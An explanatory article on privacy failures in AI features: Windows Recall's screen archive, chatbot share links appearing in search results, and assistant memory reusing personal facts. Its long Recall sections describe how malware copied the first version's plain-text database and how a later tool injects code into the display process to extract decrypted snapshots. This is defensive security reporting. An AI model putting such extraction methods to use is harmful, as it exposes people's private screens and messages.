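# Privacy failures in AI product features: screen recall, shared chat links and assistant memory

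## What do these features do, and what counts as a privacy failure?

Many AI products store, copy or reuse personal information as part of their service. Some record what appears on a computer screen so the owner can search it later. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people share a conversation as a web link, and can carry facts from one conversation into the next. Between 2023 and 2026, several of these features exposed information that people thought was private, often without any hacking.

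### Three kinds of feature

Activity recall records what appears on a screen and makes it searchable later. The best-known example is Recall, which Microsoft built for Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models locally. Someone who saw a recipe last week might not remember whether it was on a website, in an email or in a friend's message. Browser history helps only if it was on a website. With Recall, the person describes the recipe as they remember it, and the software finds the moment when it was on the screen, as Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* explains.

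To make this possible, the software saves an image of the screen at short intervals. Microsoft calls the image a snapshot, and the term here also covers the text and details that go with it. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), those details include the time, the window's title and how long each program was in use. The computer then converts the images and text into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, so that a search can find a match without the exact words. All of this happens on the user's computer. Microsoft states in *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* that it cannot view the snapshots and that Recall does not share them with anyone else.

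An ordinary computer keeps documents, emails and a list of visited addresses. Activity recall adds a record of what appeared on the screen. That record can include a medical letter that somebody opened for ten seconds, or a message that a friend had set to delete itself after an hour. Recall has a filter for passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers, but a private message has no standard format for a filter to recognise.

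A share link is a web address that shows a copy of a chatbot conversation to anyone who has it, without a password. Someone who has asked a chatbot to compare two heating systems might send the link to a partner instead of pasting the text into an email. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* confirms that anyone with a link from a personal account can open it, and that the creator cannot restrict it to particular people or set an expiry date. Claude's public links work similarly. Each address is a long random string that nobody could guess, but anyone who receives it can forward or post it, and Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* advises people to "treat a public link as public".

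So anyone with the link can open the chat, although the user had only the partner in mind. This is a design choice, since both companies offer paying organisations more restricted links. A link from a ChatGPT business workspace opens only for members of that workspace, and Claude's business plans require viewers to sign in.

A memory feature carries facts from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch, when ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. *PersistBench* (2026), a study of when language models should forget, notes that Claude and Google's Gemini also have memory across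 conversations. In the design it studies, the software puts remembered facts into the system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's question, so a fact can reach the model even when it is unrelated to the question.

Assistant memory adds the possibility that information given in one setting will be reused in another. This is harmless for some facts, such as a taste for Thai food, but a diagnosis that somebody mentioned while asking about sleep could do harm if it appeared in a draft letter to an employer. Users are also poorly placed to anticipate this. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a paper on memory and privacy in chatbots, cites several studies in which users of ChatGPT's memory did not fully know what it stored. OpenAI's controls make it difficult to find out, because the summary of remembered facts omits some of them and deleting a conversation does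 not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

### What counts as a privacy failure

A privacy failure is exposure that the people affected did not expect or could not control. This is broader than the usual idea of a data breach, in which an intruder gets past some protection, because it includes cases with no intruder, such as a share link that turns up in a search engine.

Exposure means that an unexpected person or program could read the information, or that it appeared where the people affected did not expect it. This definition does not require proof that a stranger read it, because a person whose conversation appeared in search results usually cannot find out who opened it. The people affected include many who never used the product, such as a friend whose message was on the screen or a relative whose illness somebody described to a chatbot.

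Exposure can be a privacy failure if people either didn't expect it or can't control it. A user may never press a working delete button because they don't know the page is public. The friend who sent the disappearing message may know about screen archives and still be unable to delete anything from one.

A definition based on people's expectations has a drawback, because some people do not read what they are shown. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, raises this in fairness to one company, whose users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer before their conversations went to a public feed. This is a reasonable point about blame, but strangers could still read the conversations. If misreading a notice is common, its wording and placement are a better explanation than individual carelessness. The definition does not cover someone who knowingly posts a conversation on a forum.

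### Four causes

Weak storage means keeping information where another person or program can read it. Encryption at rest, the common kind, mainly protects files on a stolen computer. When the owner signs in and runs software, the system decrypts files for that software. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont points out in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that physical theft "isn't what criminal hackers do". They use malicious programs that automatically collect saved usernames and passwords.

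Such a program is often same-user malware, malicious software that runs with the ordinary permissions of the person logged in. It can open any file the owner's programs can, without an administrator's password, because the operating system treats its requests as the owner's. Willison (2024), a programmer who commented on Beaumont's findings, observed that a screen archive gives malware a single file of valuable information to target. A fingerprint check before each use reduces the opportunity, but malware can wait until the owner has passed the check and then try to "ride along", in Microsoft's phrase, with the owner's access.

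Wrong publication controls are a different kind of fault. A publication control, such as a sign-in requirement or an instruction to search engines, determines who can find or open a page, and it is wrong when it lets in more readers than it should. The error can be hard to spot because each part may look correct on its own. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found pages with an instruction not to list them in search results, but the site also told Google not to fetch those pages, and a search engine can't read an instruction on a page it doesn't fetch.

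A control with a misleading interface works as its makers intended, so an engineer testing it would find no bug, but people misunderstand what it does. For example, someone may press "Share" to send a chat to a friend, when the team that built the button meant it to publish the chat.

Reuse out of context happens when the assistant uses a fact that the user gave for one purpose in a task with a different purpose. This can happen without an intruder or a public page, even if the storage is secure and the settings work as described.

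One product can have several of these causes at once. For example, a share link with poor instructions for search engines may also have a confusing button. The distinction matters because fixing one cause often does nothing about another, as stronger encryption would not have helped anyone who pressed the wrong button.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was given. This describes reuse out of context better than dividing information into public and private does. *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives an example: many people would not mind their doctor passing their records to another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

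Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it is about;
- the type of information, such as symptoms, grades or salary;
- the terms of transmission (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle"), for example with the subject's consent, in confidence, by sale or because a law requires it.

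A change in any of them can break a norm. Suppose a person sends a friend a link to a conversation about a health problem, and a search engine later lists the page. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient has changed from one friend to anybody who searches, and the understanding that the friend would keep it private no longer holds. Nissenbaum makes a similar argument about court records. A paper file in a courthouse and a page on the internet reach very different readers under different conditions, although defenders of such records say that a public record is public wherever it is.

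Nissenbaum's theory rejects the idea that any collection of data violates privacy, so an archive that only its owner can read may break no norm when it holds the owner's own recipes. But the friend sent the disappearing message on the understanding that it would vanish, and keeping it in the archive breaks those terms even if no thief ever opens the file.

Memory features are hard to describe with the five parameters alone. When an assistant brings up an old diagnosis in an answer about careers, the subject, the type of information and the recipient may all be unchanged, since the user is talking to the same assistant, and only the use is different. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding use as another parameter. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", with health and finance rules and company takeovers in mind. Assistant memory strengthens the case for adding it.

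A second difficulty is that a theory based on norms needs norms to exist, and people have had far less time to settle what a chatbot may do with what users confide than what a doctor may repeat. For such cases, Nissenbaum proposes mapping the flow of information, then judging it by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purpose of the setting. For example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. A user who withholds facts from an assistant for the same reason will get worse answers.

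This goes further than "notice and choice", the approach behind most privacy policies, which accepts a practice once the company has announced it and let people refuse. Users still care a good deal about procedure. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey in which 300 ChatGPT users judged short invented scenarios. Their judgements depended more on safeguards such as anonymisation than on how trustworthy the recipient was.

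### Privacy by design, defaults and impact assessments

Privacy by design means building data protection into a product from the start, with protective defaults, instead of adding it after complaints. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed the idea in the 1990s. It became a legal duty in Europe with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 25 requires protective measures both when an organisation decides how to process data and while it does so. By default, the organisation may process only the data necessary for each purpose, and may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without some action by the individual. A share link meets the wording of the last rule because the user has to press a button, but it is much less clear whether this should count if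 the user pressed it under a false impression.

An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature runs until the user turns it off. The difference is large in practice because many people leave settings as they find them. The word "optional" fits both, and Beaumont accused Microsoft of "wordsmithing" for calling Recall optional when it was on by default. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would become opt-in. However, opting in covers only the user, and the other people who appear on the screen are not asked.

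A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a documented analysis of risks to people, which an organisation makes before high-risk data processing begins. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly when it uses new technologies. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *What is a DPIA?* that an assessment need not remove all risk, but should help to show whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. These are the GDPR's rules as the EU adopted them in 2016, and they may change. On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the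 European Parliament must also agree before any amendment becomes law.

### The main cases

The table gives the main cause of each case. Its dates for Recall come from Microsoft and from Voss, who keeps a timeline of the feature on a personal blog. The date for the ChatGPT links comes from *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks* in Tom's Guide, and the date for the wider memory comes from a notice on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). Horne and Southern are the sources for the remaining two cases.

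| Feature | Company | Date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, first version | Microsoft | May 2024 | Weak storage |
| Recall, rebuilt version | Microsoft | Released April 2025, challenged March 2026 | Weak storage, which Microsoft disputes |
| ChatGPT memory of all past conversations | OpenAI | April 2025 | Reuse out of context (a continuing risk, with no single incident) |
| Public feed in the Meta AI app | Meta | Summer 2025 | Misleading interface |
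| ChatGPT share links in Google results | OpenAI | August 2025 | Wrong publication controls |
| Claude share links in Google results | Anthropic | July 2026 | Wrong publication controls |

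## How did the first version of Windows Recall expose what it recorded?

The first version of Recall wrote the text of almost everything on the screen to an ordinary, unencrypted file in the user's own folder. Any malicious program that the user ran by accident could copy that file. Researchers showed this within two weeks of Microsoft's announcement, and Microsoft withdrew the feature before it reached the computers it was made for.

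### How the May 2024 design worked

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June. The transcript of the launch event, Nadella and Mehdi's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), includes a demonstration by Carolina Hernandez, whose team built the feature. Hernandez wanted to find a blue trouser suit that the family had discussed in a group chat about three weeks earlier. She described the suit in ordinary words, and Recall found the chat.

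Behind that search were four steps, all on the user's computer:

1. Windows saved an image of the screen every five seconds, provided that the screen had changed since the last image, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*.
2. Text recognition software, the kind that turns a scanned page into editable text, read the words in each image.
3. Recall wrote those words to a database in SQLite, a common format that keeps a whole database in one ordinary file. With them went details such as window titles, times, and actions like minimising a window.
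4. Recall put the images in a folder beside the database.

Recall captures the screen every five seconds unless nothing has changed, so it takes at most 5,760 snapshots in an eight-hour day. Cunningham, a reporter who tried the feature for Ars Technica, found in *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn't earned* that each image took up 500 to 600 KB on a high-resolution screen. On a PC with 256 GB of storage, Recall could by default fill about 25 GB, enough for roughly three months of use. Those figures imply around 500 snapshots a day, or about one a minute through a working day.

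### What the text added for a thief

Three months at that rate comes to about 45,000 images. A thief with only the images would need to look through them or run text recognition to find a bank statement or a private message. But Recall had already run text recognition and stored the results in a database in plain text, so a thief could search it for a bank's name and get the matching entries with their times.

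The text was also far smaller than the images. Beaumont, the security researcher who examined Recall before its release, said that the database compresses well and that several days of work took up about 90 KB, less than a fifth the size of one of Cunningham's images. At 20 megabits a second, uploading 25 GB of images would take nearly three hours, while uploading 90 KB would take less than a tenth of a second.

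The database's regular structure helps criminals who have many victims. According to Beaumont, they rarely examine each computer by hand. He says they use programs to collect the same kinds of file from every machine, then sell the results in online marketplaces. Recall's database suits this method because it has the same layout on every PC and sorts entries by application. Beaumont built a website that could instantly search an uploaded Recall database, so a buyer would have little work left to do.

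### What Microsoft promised and what testers found

At the launch, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi promised to keep the Recall index "private and local and secure" and to put users "completely in control" (Nadella and Mehdi).

Beaumont confirmed that Recall did its processing on the computer, and Cunningham found that it worked without an internet connection. This kept the snapshots away from Microsoft, but other software on the computer could still send them elsewhere. Microsoft nevertheless claimed that an attacker would need to get hold of the computer, unlock it and sign in, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool* (2024). Malware running under the owner's account doesn't need to do any of this, because it runs after the owner has signed in.

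Recall's data was also encrypted, but only by the general disk encryption in Windows. Windows Central's *Microsoft should recall Windows Recall* pointed out that this protects the data if the laptop is stolen, but not from malware while the owner is logged in.

Microsoft also said that people with separate accounts on a shared PC could not see each other's screenshots (quoted in TechRadar's *Windows Recall sounds like a privacy nightmare*). Cunningham tested this from a second account with administrator rights. After one click on a Windows permission prompt, Cunningham could open all of the first account's screenshots and its whole database.

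At first, reports differed on whether a thief needed administrator rights. Windows Central described a protected folder that required them, although an attacker could easily get around the restriction. Beaumont wrote that an ordinary account was enough and promised to explain how later. By 7 June, Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) also described theft without administrator access as trivially easy. This matters because a program that needs no special rights can run without a prompt that might alert the owner.

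Recall's privacy controls also had gaps. Users could pause Recall, delete snapshots, and exclude apps and websites. In May, Microsoft said on its support page that website exclusions would work in Edge and other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, according to Neowin's *Microsoft shares more info about privacy controls in the new 'Recall' feature* (2024). Beaumont found that they worked only in Edge, so Recall would still have recorded an excluded bank website if the user opened it in Chrome. Beaumont also found that Recall captured private windows in Firefox and Tor Browser.

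The first version of Recall lacked the filter for passwords and card numbers that was added later. Microsoft warned in its FAQ, which Beaumont quoted, that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers". Anyone who made a password visible while typing it could therefore have left a readable copy in the database.

### The tests with malware

Beaumont got Recall running on a computer without the AI chip that Copilot+ PCs contain. On 30 May he said in a post, which Security Affairs reproduces, that the theft of the database was already automated. The full account was published by 1 June.

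The test used an off-the-shelf infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords. The computer was running Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security software for organisations. Defender detected the infostealer, but its automatic response took more than ten minutes to begin, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data.

This was one test on one computer, so it does not show how often Defender would respond this slowly. Beaumont also withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time to act. A faster response after detection might not have helped much, because the file was so small that months of text could be sent over an average broadband connection in a few seconds.

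A few days later, a public tool let anyone try something similar. The cybersecurity researcher Alexander Hagenah, under the username xaitax, created the project on 3 June and released the first version of *TotalRecall* (2024) on 4 June. The tool finds the Recall folder and copies the database and images to another folder. It can then search the text by date or keyword, and it writes a summary of what it found. An update on 6 June added a step that changes the folder's permissions so that the tool can read it.

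TotalRecall had no encryption to break while the owner was logged in, and Hagenah called it "very basic" database work. In a sample run on a small archive of 46 images, a search for "password" returned 32 results. Each result shows only that the word had appeared on the screen, perhaps on a sign-in page, not that the tool had found a password. The tool left its copy on the same computer. A criminal would still have needed to get a program onto the victim's PC and send the copy out, but infostealers already do both. Cunningham independently confirmed that the raw data was easy to find and read.

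Thurrott argued in *Microsoft, Please Address the Recall Concerns Immediately* that these tests did not apply to the Copilot+ PCs Microsoft was going to sell, because those had to meet stricter security requirements than the machines the testers used. Nobody could yet buy a Copilot+ PC to check. Cunningham asked Microsoft whether customers would get the same version of Recall, but had received no answer by publication.

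The extra requirements included protections such as a security chip and stronger fingerprint and face recognition, which make it harder to tamper with the computer or steal the owner's credentials. But a program with permission to open an unencrypted file can still read it, whatever chip is in the machine. Microsoft soon added encryption to Recall itself on those same PCs, which also weakens the objection.

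### Did Recall make an infected PC much worse?

Windows Central's reviewer, Zac Bowden, found the outrage "somewhat overblown" because malware on an unlocked PC can already read documents, pictures and downloads, and most people do not worry about this every day. This is a fair objection to the idea that Recall created the danger of malware.

Recall would still have given the thief much more, since it also kept what the owner had only looked at. According to threedots.ovh's *Recall* (2024), a blog post about the security model, browser caches are a poor substitute because they expire and may miss pages. Spyware can record the screen itself, but only after it infects the computer. With Recall, malware could have taken the previous three months of recordings on the day it infected the computer.

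The blog post also notes that Apple's macOS can block even an administrator from certain folders. That protection has had weaknesses, but it shows that a desktop computer need not give every program the same access to the owner's files. Microsoft had chosen to store Recall's unusually sensitive archive under the ordinary file-access rules.

### Deleted messages and people who never agreed

Beaumont found that emails and chat messages stayed in the database after the user had deleted them, as did messages set to disappear. Deleting a message removes it from the messaging app but not the picture of it, which is stored separately. Beaumont wrote that the copy would remain indefinitely. That seems too strong, at least for the images, because according to Microsoft's documentation, Recall deletes the oldest snapshots when it reaches a storage limit. On a small disk, a message that its sender expected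 to last an hour might still remain for three months.

Windows gave apps a way to remove their own activity records, but each developer would have had to build this in. About two weeks before the planned launch, threedots.ovh could find no documentation on how it should work with Recall.

People who sent messages to a Recall user had no say in whether Recall recorded them. Slashdot's *Is the New 'Recall' Feature in Windows a Security and Privacy Nightmare?* (2024) quotes Beaumont's warning, which covered disappearing messages that "you or a friend" might use. The launch demonstration included a harmless example. The chat about the trouser suit contained messages from relatives, which would have been in the archive even if every relative had turned Recall off on their own computers.

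The same applies to a business's customers. If an insurance company employee looked up a claim, Recall could keep a copy on the employee's laptop, outside the company's records system. A thief could then collect customer data without touching that system, and the company might not know where the leak came from. Even without a theft, the company would find it harder to delete old records on time or to correct a mistake in every copy, as threedots.ovh notes.

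Some of the people most at risk were victims of domestic abuse, because an abuser often has access to their partner's computer and would not need to hack it. Beaumont reported that privacy specialists were extremely worried about homes with domestic abuse. An abuser could have used Recall to search the computer for the name of a refuge or a lawyer, even if the partner had cleared the browser history.

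### On by default

Recall would have started recording unless the user turned it off. According to *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (2024), a collection of reactions from the time, the setup screen had no switch to turn it off, only a box that would open the settings once setup was over. Someone who clicked through setup to start using a new laptop would have left Recall running.

Beaumont found that Recall was also on by default for organisations that manage their computers with Microsoft's Intune service, until an administrator changed a policy. Having it on by default raises the risk for every user, because criminals have more reason to adapt their programs to a file that exists on most new PCs than to one on only a few enthusiasts' machines.

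### The changes of June 2024

Microsoft announced changes on 7 June, three days after TotalRecall appeared. Recall would be opt-in. Users would also have to set up Windows Hello, which signs them in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before viewing or searching the archive. Recall would decrypt snapshots only after the user passed this check, and Microsoft said it had encrypted the search database.

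By announcing that it would encrypt the database, Microsoft came close to admitting that the database had not been secure. But in the same announcement it described Recall as "completely private" and attributed the changes to customer feedback, without mentioning a flaw or the researchers who had found one.

The changes addressed the simplest attack, since a program that copied the database while Recall was closed would now get encrypted data. They did less to protect friends and relatives whose messages appeared on the user's screen. The collection of reactions also includes the criticism that the new setup screen put its "Yes, save" button where people expect "Next", so a user in a hurry could still turn Recall on by accident.

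On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the new computers. It planned to release the feature first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Even More on Windows Recall* (2024) reported that members would need a Copilot+ PC to try it. According to Windows Central, Microsoft did not release Recall to the public until April 2025, after it had rebuilt the storage around an isolated area of memory.

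Most customers narrowly avoided this exposure. The people who ran the exposed version were mainly testers who had switched it on with an unofficial tool, and the data taken in Beaumont's demonstration was Beaumont's own. But Microsoft had been taking orders since 20 May for computers that would have begun recording as soon as their owners set them up. It had also kept Recall out of its usual public testing, and outsiders could examine the feature only because a preview of Windows already contained the code.

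## Did the rebuilt Recall close the exposure?

The rebuilt Recall closed the easiest route to the archive. Malware can no longer copy a readable database from the owner's folder, because Recall encrypts what it stores and decrypts it only after the owner signs in. But in 2026, a researcher showed that malware could wait for that sign-in and then collect the decrypted snapshots. Microsoft responded that Recall was working as designed.

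### The September 2024 design

Microsoft published the new architecture on 27 September 2024, less than four months after the first TotalRecall tool appeared. Recall stayed opt-in, and Microsoft said users could also remove it from Windows.

The larger change was to the storage. Recall now encrypts each snapshot with its own key and also encrypts the vectors it uses for searching. The PC's own security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), protects the keys, so a thief who copied the files to another computer could not open them there. Recall also ties the keys to one user's identity. Cunningham had opened a person's whole archive from a second account on the same PC, and Microsoft says other users can no longer do this.

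Disk encryption had not stopped the owner's own programs from reading the first database, so the new design also limits where data can be decrypted. Recall decrypts and searches its data inside a VBS enclave, a region of memory that a hypervisor isolates from the rest of the computer. The hypervisor is software that runs beneath Windows, so it can keep administrators and even the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, out of the enclave.

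Users unlock Recall with Windows Hello. They must first register a face or fingerprint, but once Recall is set up they can also use a PIN, so a broken sensor does not lock them out. Permission expires after a time, and Recall limits how quickly a program can send requests. If malware tampers with the security settings, they return to safe defaults.

A PC also cannot release the keys unless it has started up securely. Members of the Windows Insider Program who received the rebuilt feature in November 2024 had to turn on disk encryption and Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

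These measures defeat the original attack, in which a program copied a folder and searched it. They do less against a person who knows the owner's PIN. The technology news site Chipp.in notes that Recall does not block remote desktop software, which lets someone control one computer from another, although that person must still authenticate. An abusive partner who has learned the PIN could probably search the archive, perhaps remotely.

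### Where the data leaves the enclave

Suppose a user wants to find the blue trouser suit from the launch demonstration again. In the rebuilt version, the search works like this:

1. The user opens Recall and looks at the camera. Windows Hello recognises the face and authorises access for a limited time.
2. The user describes the suit. The Recall window sends the description to the Snapshot Service, a background program that communicates with the enclave.
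3. Inside the enclave, Recall compares the description with the encrypted index and finds the group chat.
4. The enclave decrypts the matching snapshots and returns them to the Snapshot Service. **This is where the data leaves the enclave.**
5. The Recall window receives the decrypted snapshots and draws them on the screen.

The protection weakens over the last two steps. The Snapshot Service runs outside the enclave, but as a Windows protected process it has the same defences as antivirus software, so other programs have difficulty reading its memory. The Recall window has no such defences.

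Microsoft describes the user interface as "untrusted", which in security engineering means that the rest of the system should stay safe even if an attacker controls the interface. The design achieves this for the encryption keys, which never reach the interface. But the interface must receive the decrypted pictures when the user asks to see them.

Some exposure at this point is hard to avoid because programs on a Windows PC can usually take screenshots. Malware can therefore copy whatever the owner looks at, in Recall or anywhere else. The severity of the exposure depends on how much else the malware can copy. A search might show the owner a dozen snapshots, while an archive covering three months could hold about 45,000.

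In its description of the rebuilt Recall, Microsoft acknowledges that the Snapshot Service must release what the user requests, and says the design aims to reduce theft outside normal use. The time limit and the limits on requests are meant to stop malware from using one search to copy the whole archive.

### Tests of the sensitive-information filter

Recall's filter for passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers is on by default. Microsoft built it with code from Purview, a product that organisations use to find confidential data in their files. The company promises only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such details.

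Tom's Hardware tested the rebuilt Recall in December 2024, when only Windows Insiders could use it. The tester entered sensitive details in Notepad, a PDF loan form and a home-made web page with a credit card form. Recall captured all three, but it left out the card details when the tester visited two online shops, according to gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024). gHacks pointed out that Microsoft might still fix such faults before the public release.

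The Register ran another test in August 2025, about three months after that release. The filter had improved, and Recall skipped most of the screens it was supposed to skip, but the tester got it to save some sensitive data with what Chipp.in calls "a little bit of trickery". That phrase makes the failures sound less likely than they are. A tester might leave a list of passwords unlabelled on purpose, but plenty of people keep such a list for their own use and have no reason to add a heading that software would recognise.

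The home-made form shows why this kind of filter is unreliable. A card number looks the same there as it does on a shop's payment page, so the filter probably relied on other features of the page, such as its wording or layout. Software that identifies information by its appearance has to use clues of this sort, and their quality varies:

- **Card numbers** have a known length and end in a check digit, which a formula calculates from the other digits. The check rules out about nine in ten random strings of the right length.
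- **US Social Security numbers** have nine digits and no check digit. Without a label, one can look like an order number.
- **Passwords** have no fixed format. Often the only clue is the word "password" beside them.

A stricter filter would catch more of these, but it would also discard harmless screens that the user might want to find later. People turn Recall on to find things, so Microsoft has a reason not to make the filter too strict.

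Neither test measured how often the filter fails in ordinary use, because each covered only a few pages that one person had chosen. Even a low failure rate matters in a large archive. If the filter caught 95% of screens showing a card number, and someone opened 40 such screens in three months, two would remain in the archive, and either could give a thief a card number.

The filter does not check for a diagnosis, a message about an affair or the address of a refuge. Exposing these can do more harm than exposing a card number, which a bank can replace. Their protection depends on how securely Recall stores them.

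### TotalRecall Reloaded

In 2026 Alexander Hagenah, who wrote the first TotalRecall, examined that storage again. Hagenah is an executive director at SIX Group, a financial infrastructure operator in Zurich. His new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, did not try to break the encryption. He considered it sound and called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

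The weakness was in the last step of the search, where a program called AIXHost.exe receives decrypted images, their text and details such as window titles so that it can draw the Recall timeline. Windows does not isolate this program from the owner's other software or check that all the code running in it is genuine. Malware running under the owner's account can therefore insert its own code into the program and request data through the same channels that Recall uses.

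The user still has to sign in. According to Hagenah, quoted by Windows Central, the tool prompts them to do so or "silently rides along" when they do. It then keeps the access open, which Windows Central reports can last long after the user has stopped using Recall. Hagenah says the tool can extract everything Recall has ever captured. If so, the time limit does not restrict the theft to the few snapshots the user wanted to see.

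Beaumont tested the current version separately and wrote on 11 March that "you can just read the database as a user process". CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) reports that he also found fields for tracking the user's activity that Microsoft had not publicly disclosed. No security software raised an alert. Microsoft Defender did detect the malware in his 2024 test, but that malware was a well-known infostealer, so the difference does not show that detection has become worse.

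Hagenah found two more problems that did not depend on the owner signing in. A program running under an ordinary account could delete Recall data, which might destroy evidence investigators would want after a break-in. It could also extract screenshots and read some metadata. Windows Central mentions only the most recent snapshot, so this seems to expose much less than the main attack. However, this access contradicts Microsoft's 2024 statement that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates with Windows Hello.

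### Is it a vulnerability?

Hagenah reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and included the tool's full source code. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April without classifying the behaviour as a vulnerability. Hagenah made the tool public later that month.

Microsoft told Hagenah that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall" and did not bypass a security boundary. A security boundary is a separation that the operating system is meant to enforce between parts of a system, such as two users' accounts. Windows generally does not enforce one between two programs that the same person runs. On this view, once the owner had authorised access to the data, Hagenah's tool did what any program with the owner's permissions can do.

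The company's 2024 description supports part of this argument. In it, the company said that the interface was untrusted and outside the enclave, and that other programs would receive data after authorisation. A careful reader should not have expected the enclave to protect a picture after it reached the screen.

But Hagenah points out that Microsoft also wrote, in the same description, that the time limit "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication". Latent malware is malware already waiting on the computer, which is the situation TotalRecall Reloaded reproduces.

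Microsoft could reply that "restricts" does not mean "prevents". The new design does make theft harder because malware must be running when the owner signs in to Recall, which the first version did not require. If the owner rarely opens Recall, malware has few chances to steal the data. But one sign-in can be enough to expose the whole archive, and Microsoft's wording would lead most readers to expect more protection than that. Hagenah has the stronger case on what Microsoft promised, though Microsoft is right that nobody broke the encryption or the enclave.

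The classification matters because companies usually repair vulnerabilities but have no obligation to change something that works as designed. Hagenah told CSO Online that a short-term repair would be fairly simple. Microsoft could give AIXHost.exe stronger protection against foreign code, which would block the technique he had demonstrated. Microsoft already used this kind of defence for Recall's Snapshot Service, which runs as a protected process.

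For a lasting repair, Recall would have to draw its pictures inside a protected program or keep the raw data from ever reaching the ordinary window. In the second design, the window would reserve a space on the screen for a trusted part of the computer to fill. Without such a change, Hagenah expects that "someone will find a way in", because decrypted data will still reach a program that malware can access.

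Hagenah published the source code so that security companies could learn to detect the attack before criminals developed their own version, though publication also saves criminals some of that work. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026) stated that malicious hackers had already written code to steal Recall's screenshots. It referred only to a technical overview by Beaumont for the procedure, which is not evidence of an attack on real users. GeekWire also dated the first TotalRecall to April 2025, ten months after its actual release, so its claim about malicious hackers needs better support.

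Hagenah accepts that few people are exposed, since Recall is opt-in and runs only on Copilot+ PCs, but he considers surveillance of particular people "absolutely realistic". An attacker might think it worth the effort to target a journalist or company director who uses Recall, even if a criminal looking for thousands of victims would do better to steal saved passwords.

### Apps that block Recall

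Some developers decided not to rely on Microsoft's protections. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11 (Schneier on Security, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*, 2025). Signal marks its window with a setting that video services use to stop people from copying films, so screenshots show a blank area where the conversation should be.

Signal's block helps keep disappearing messages from staying in the recipient's archive, which the enclave does not do. The block is on by default, so it protects messages on the recipient's Windows 11 computer without either person having to do anything. However, the recipient can turn it off without the sender knowing.

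Windows applies the block to every kind of screenshot, including those that users take of their own conversations. The block can also interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, which some disabled people need.

The browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard followed in July 2025. Recall does not save private browsing windows in supported browsers, so Brave reports every window to the operating system as private. AdGuard added a switch that disables Recall for the whole computer.

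All these methods depend on how Microsoft designs Windows. Signal uses a setting made for another purpose, and Microsoft has not promised Signal's users that the setting will always keep Recall out. A commenter on the Schneier post pointed out that Microsoft might change Windows so that Signal could no longer use the setting, and thought this would prove that Recall was a surveillance tool. It would not prove that, since Microsoft might have other reasons for the change.

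Some organisations preferred to avoid Recall entirely. On 14 April 2025, shortly before the public release, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned that Recall introduced "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges". The office strongly urged the university's administrators to disable it, GeekWire reports.

### Recall and its possible successor in late 2026

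Recall has reached far fewer people than its launch suggested. In April 2026, a year after the public release, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it, according to GeekWire. When GeekWire asked about plans to make Recall more widely available, Microsoft referred the reporter to two old blog posts. In July, Microsoft still described Recall on its help page as a preview for Copilot+ PCs.

In January 2026, Zac Bowden of Windows Central reported that Microsoft was rethinking Recall as part of a wider retreat from AI features in Windows. The company was reportedly trying to develop the idea further, possibly under another name.

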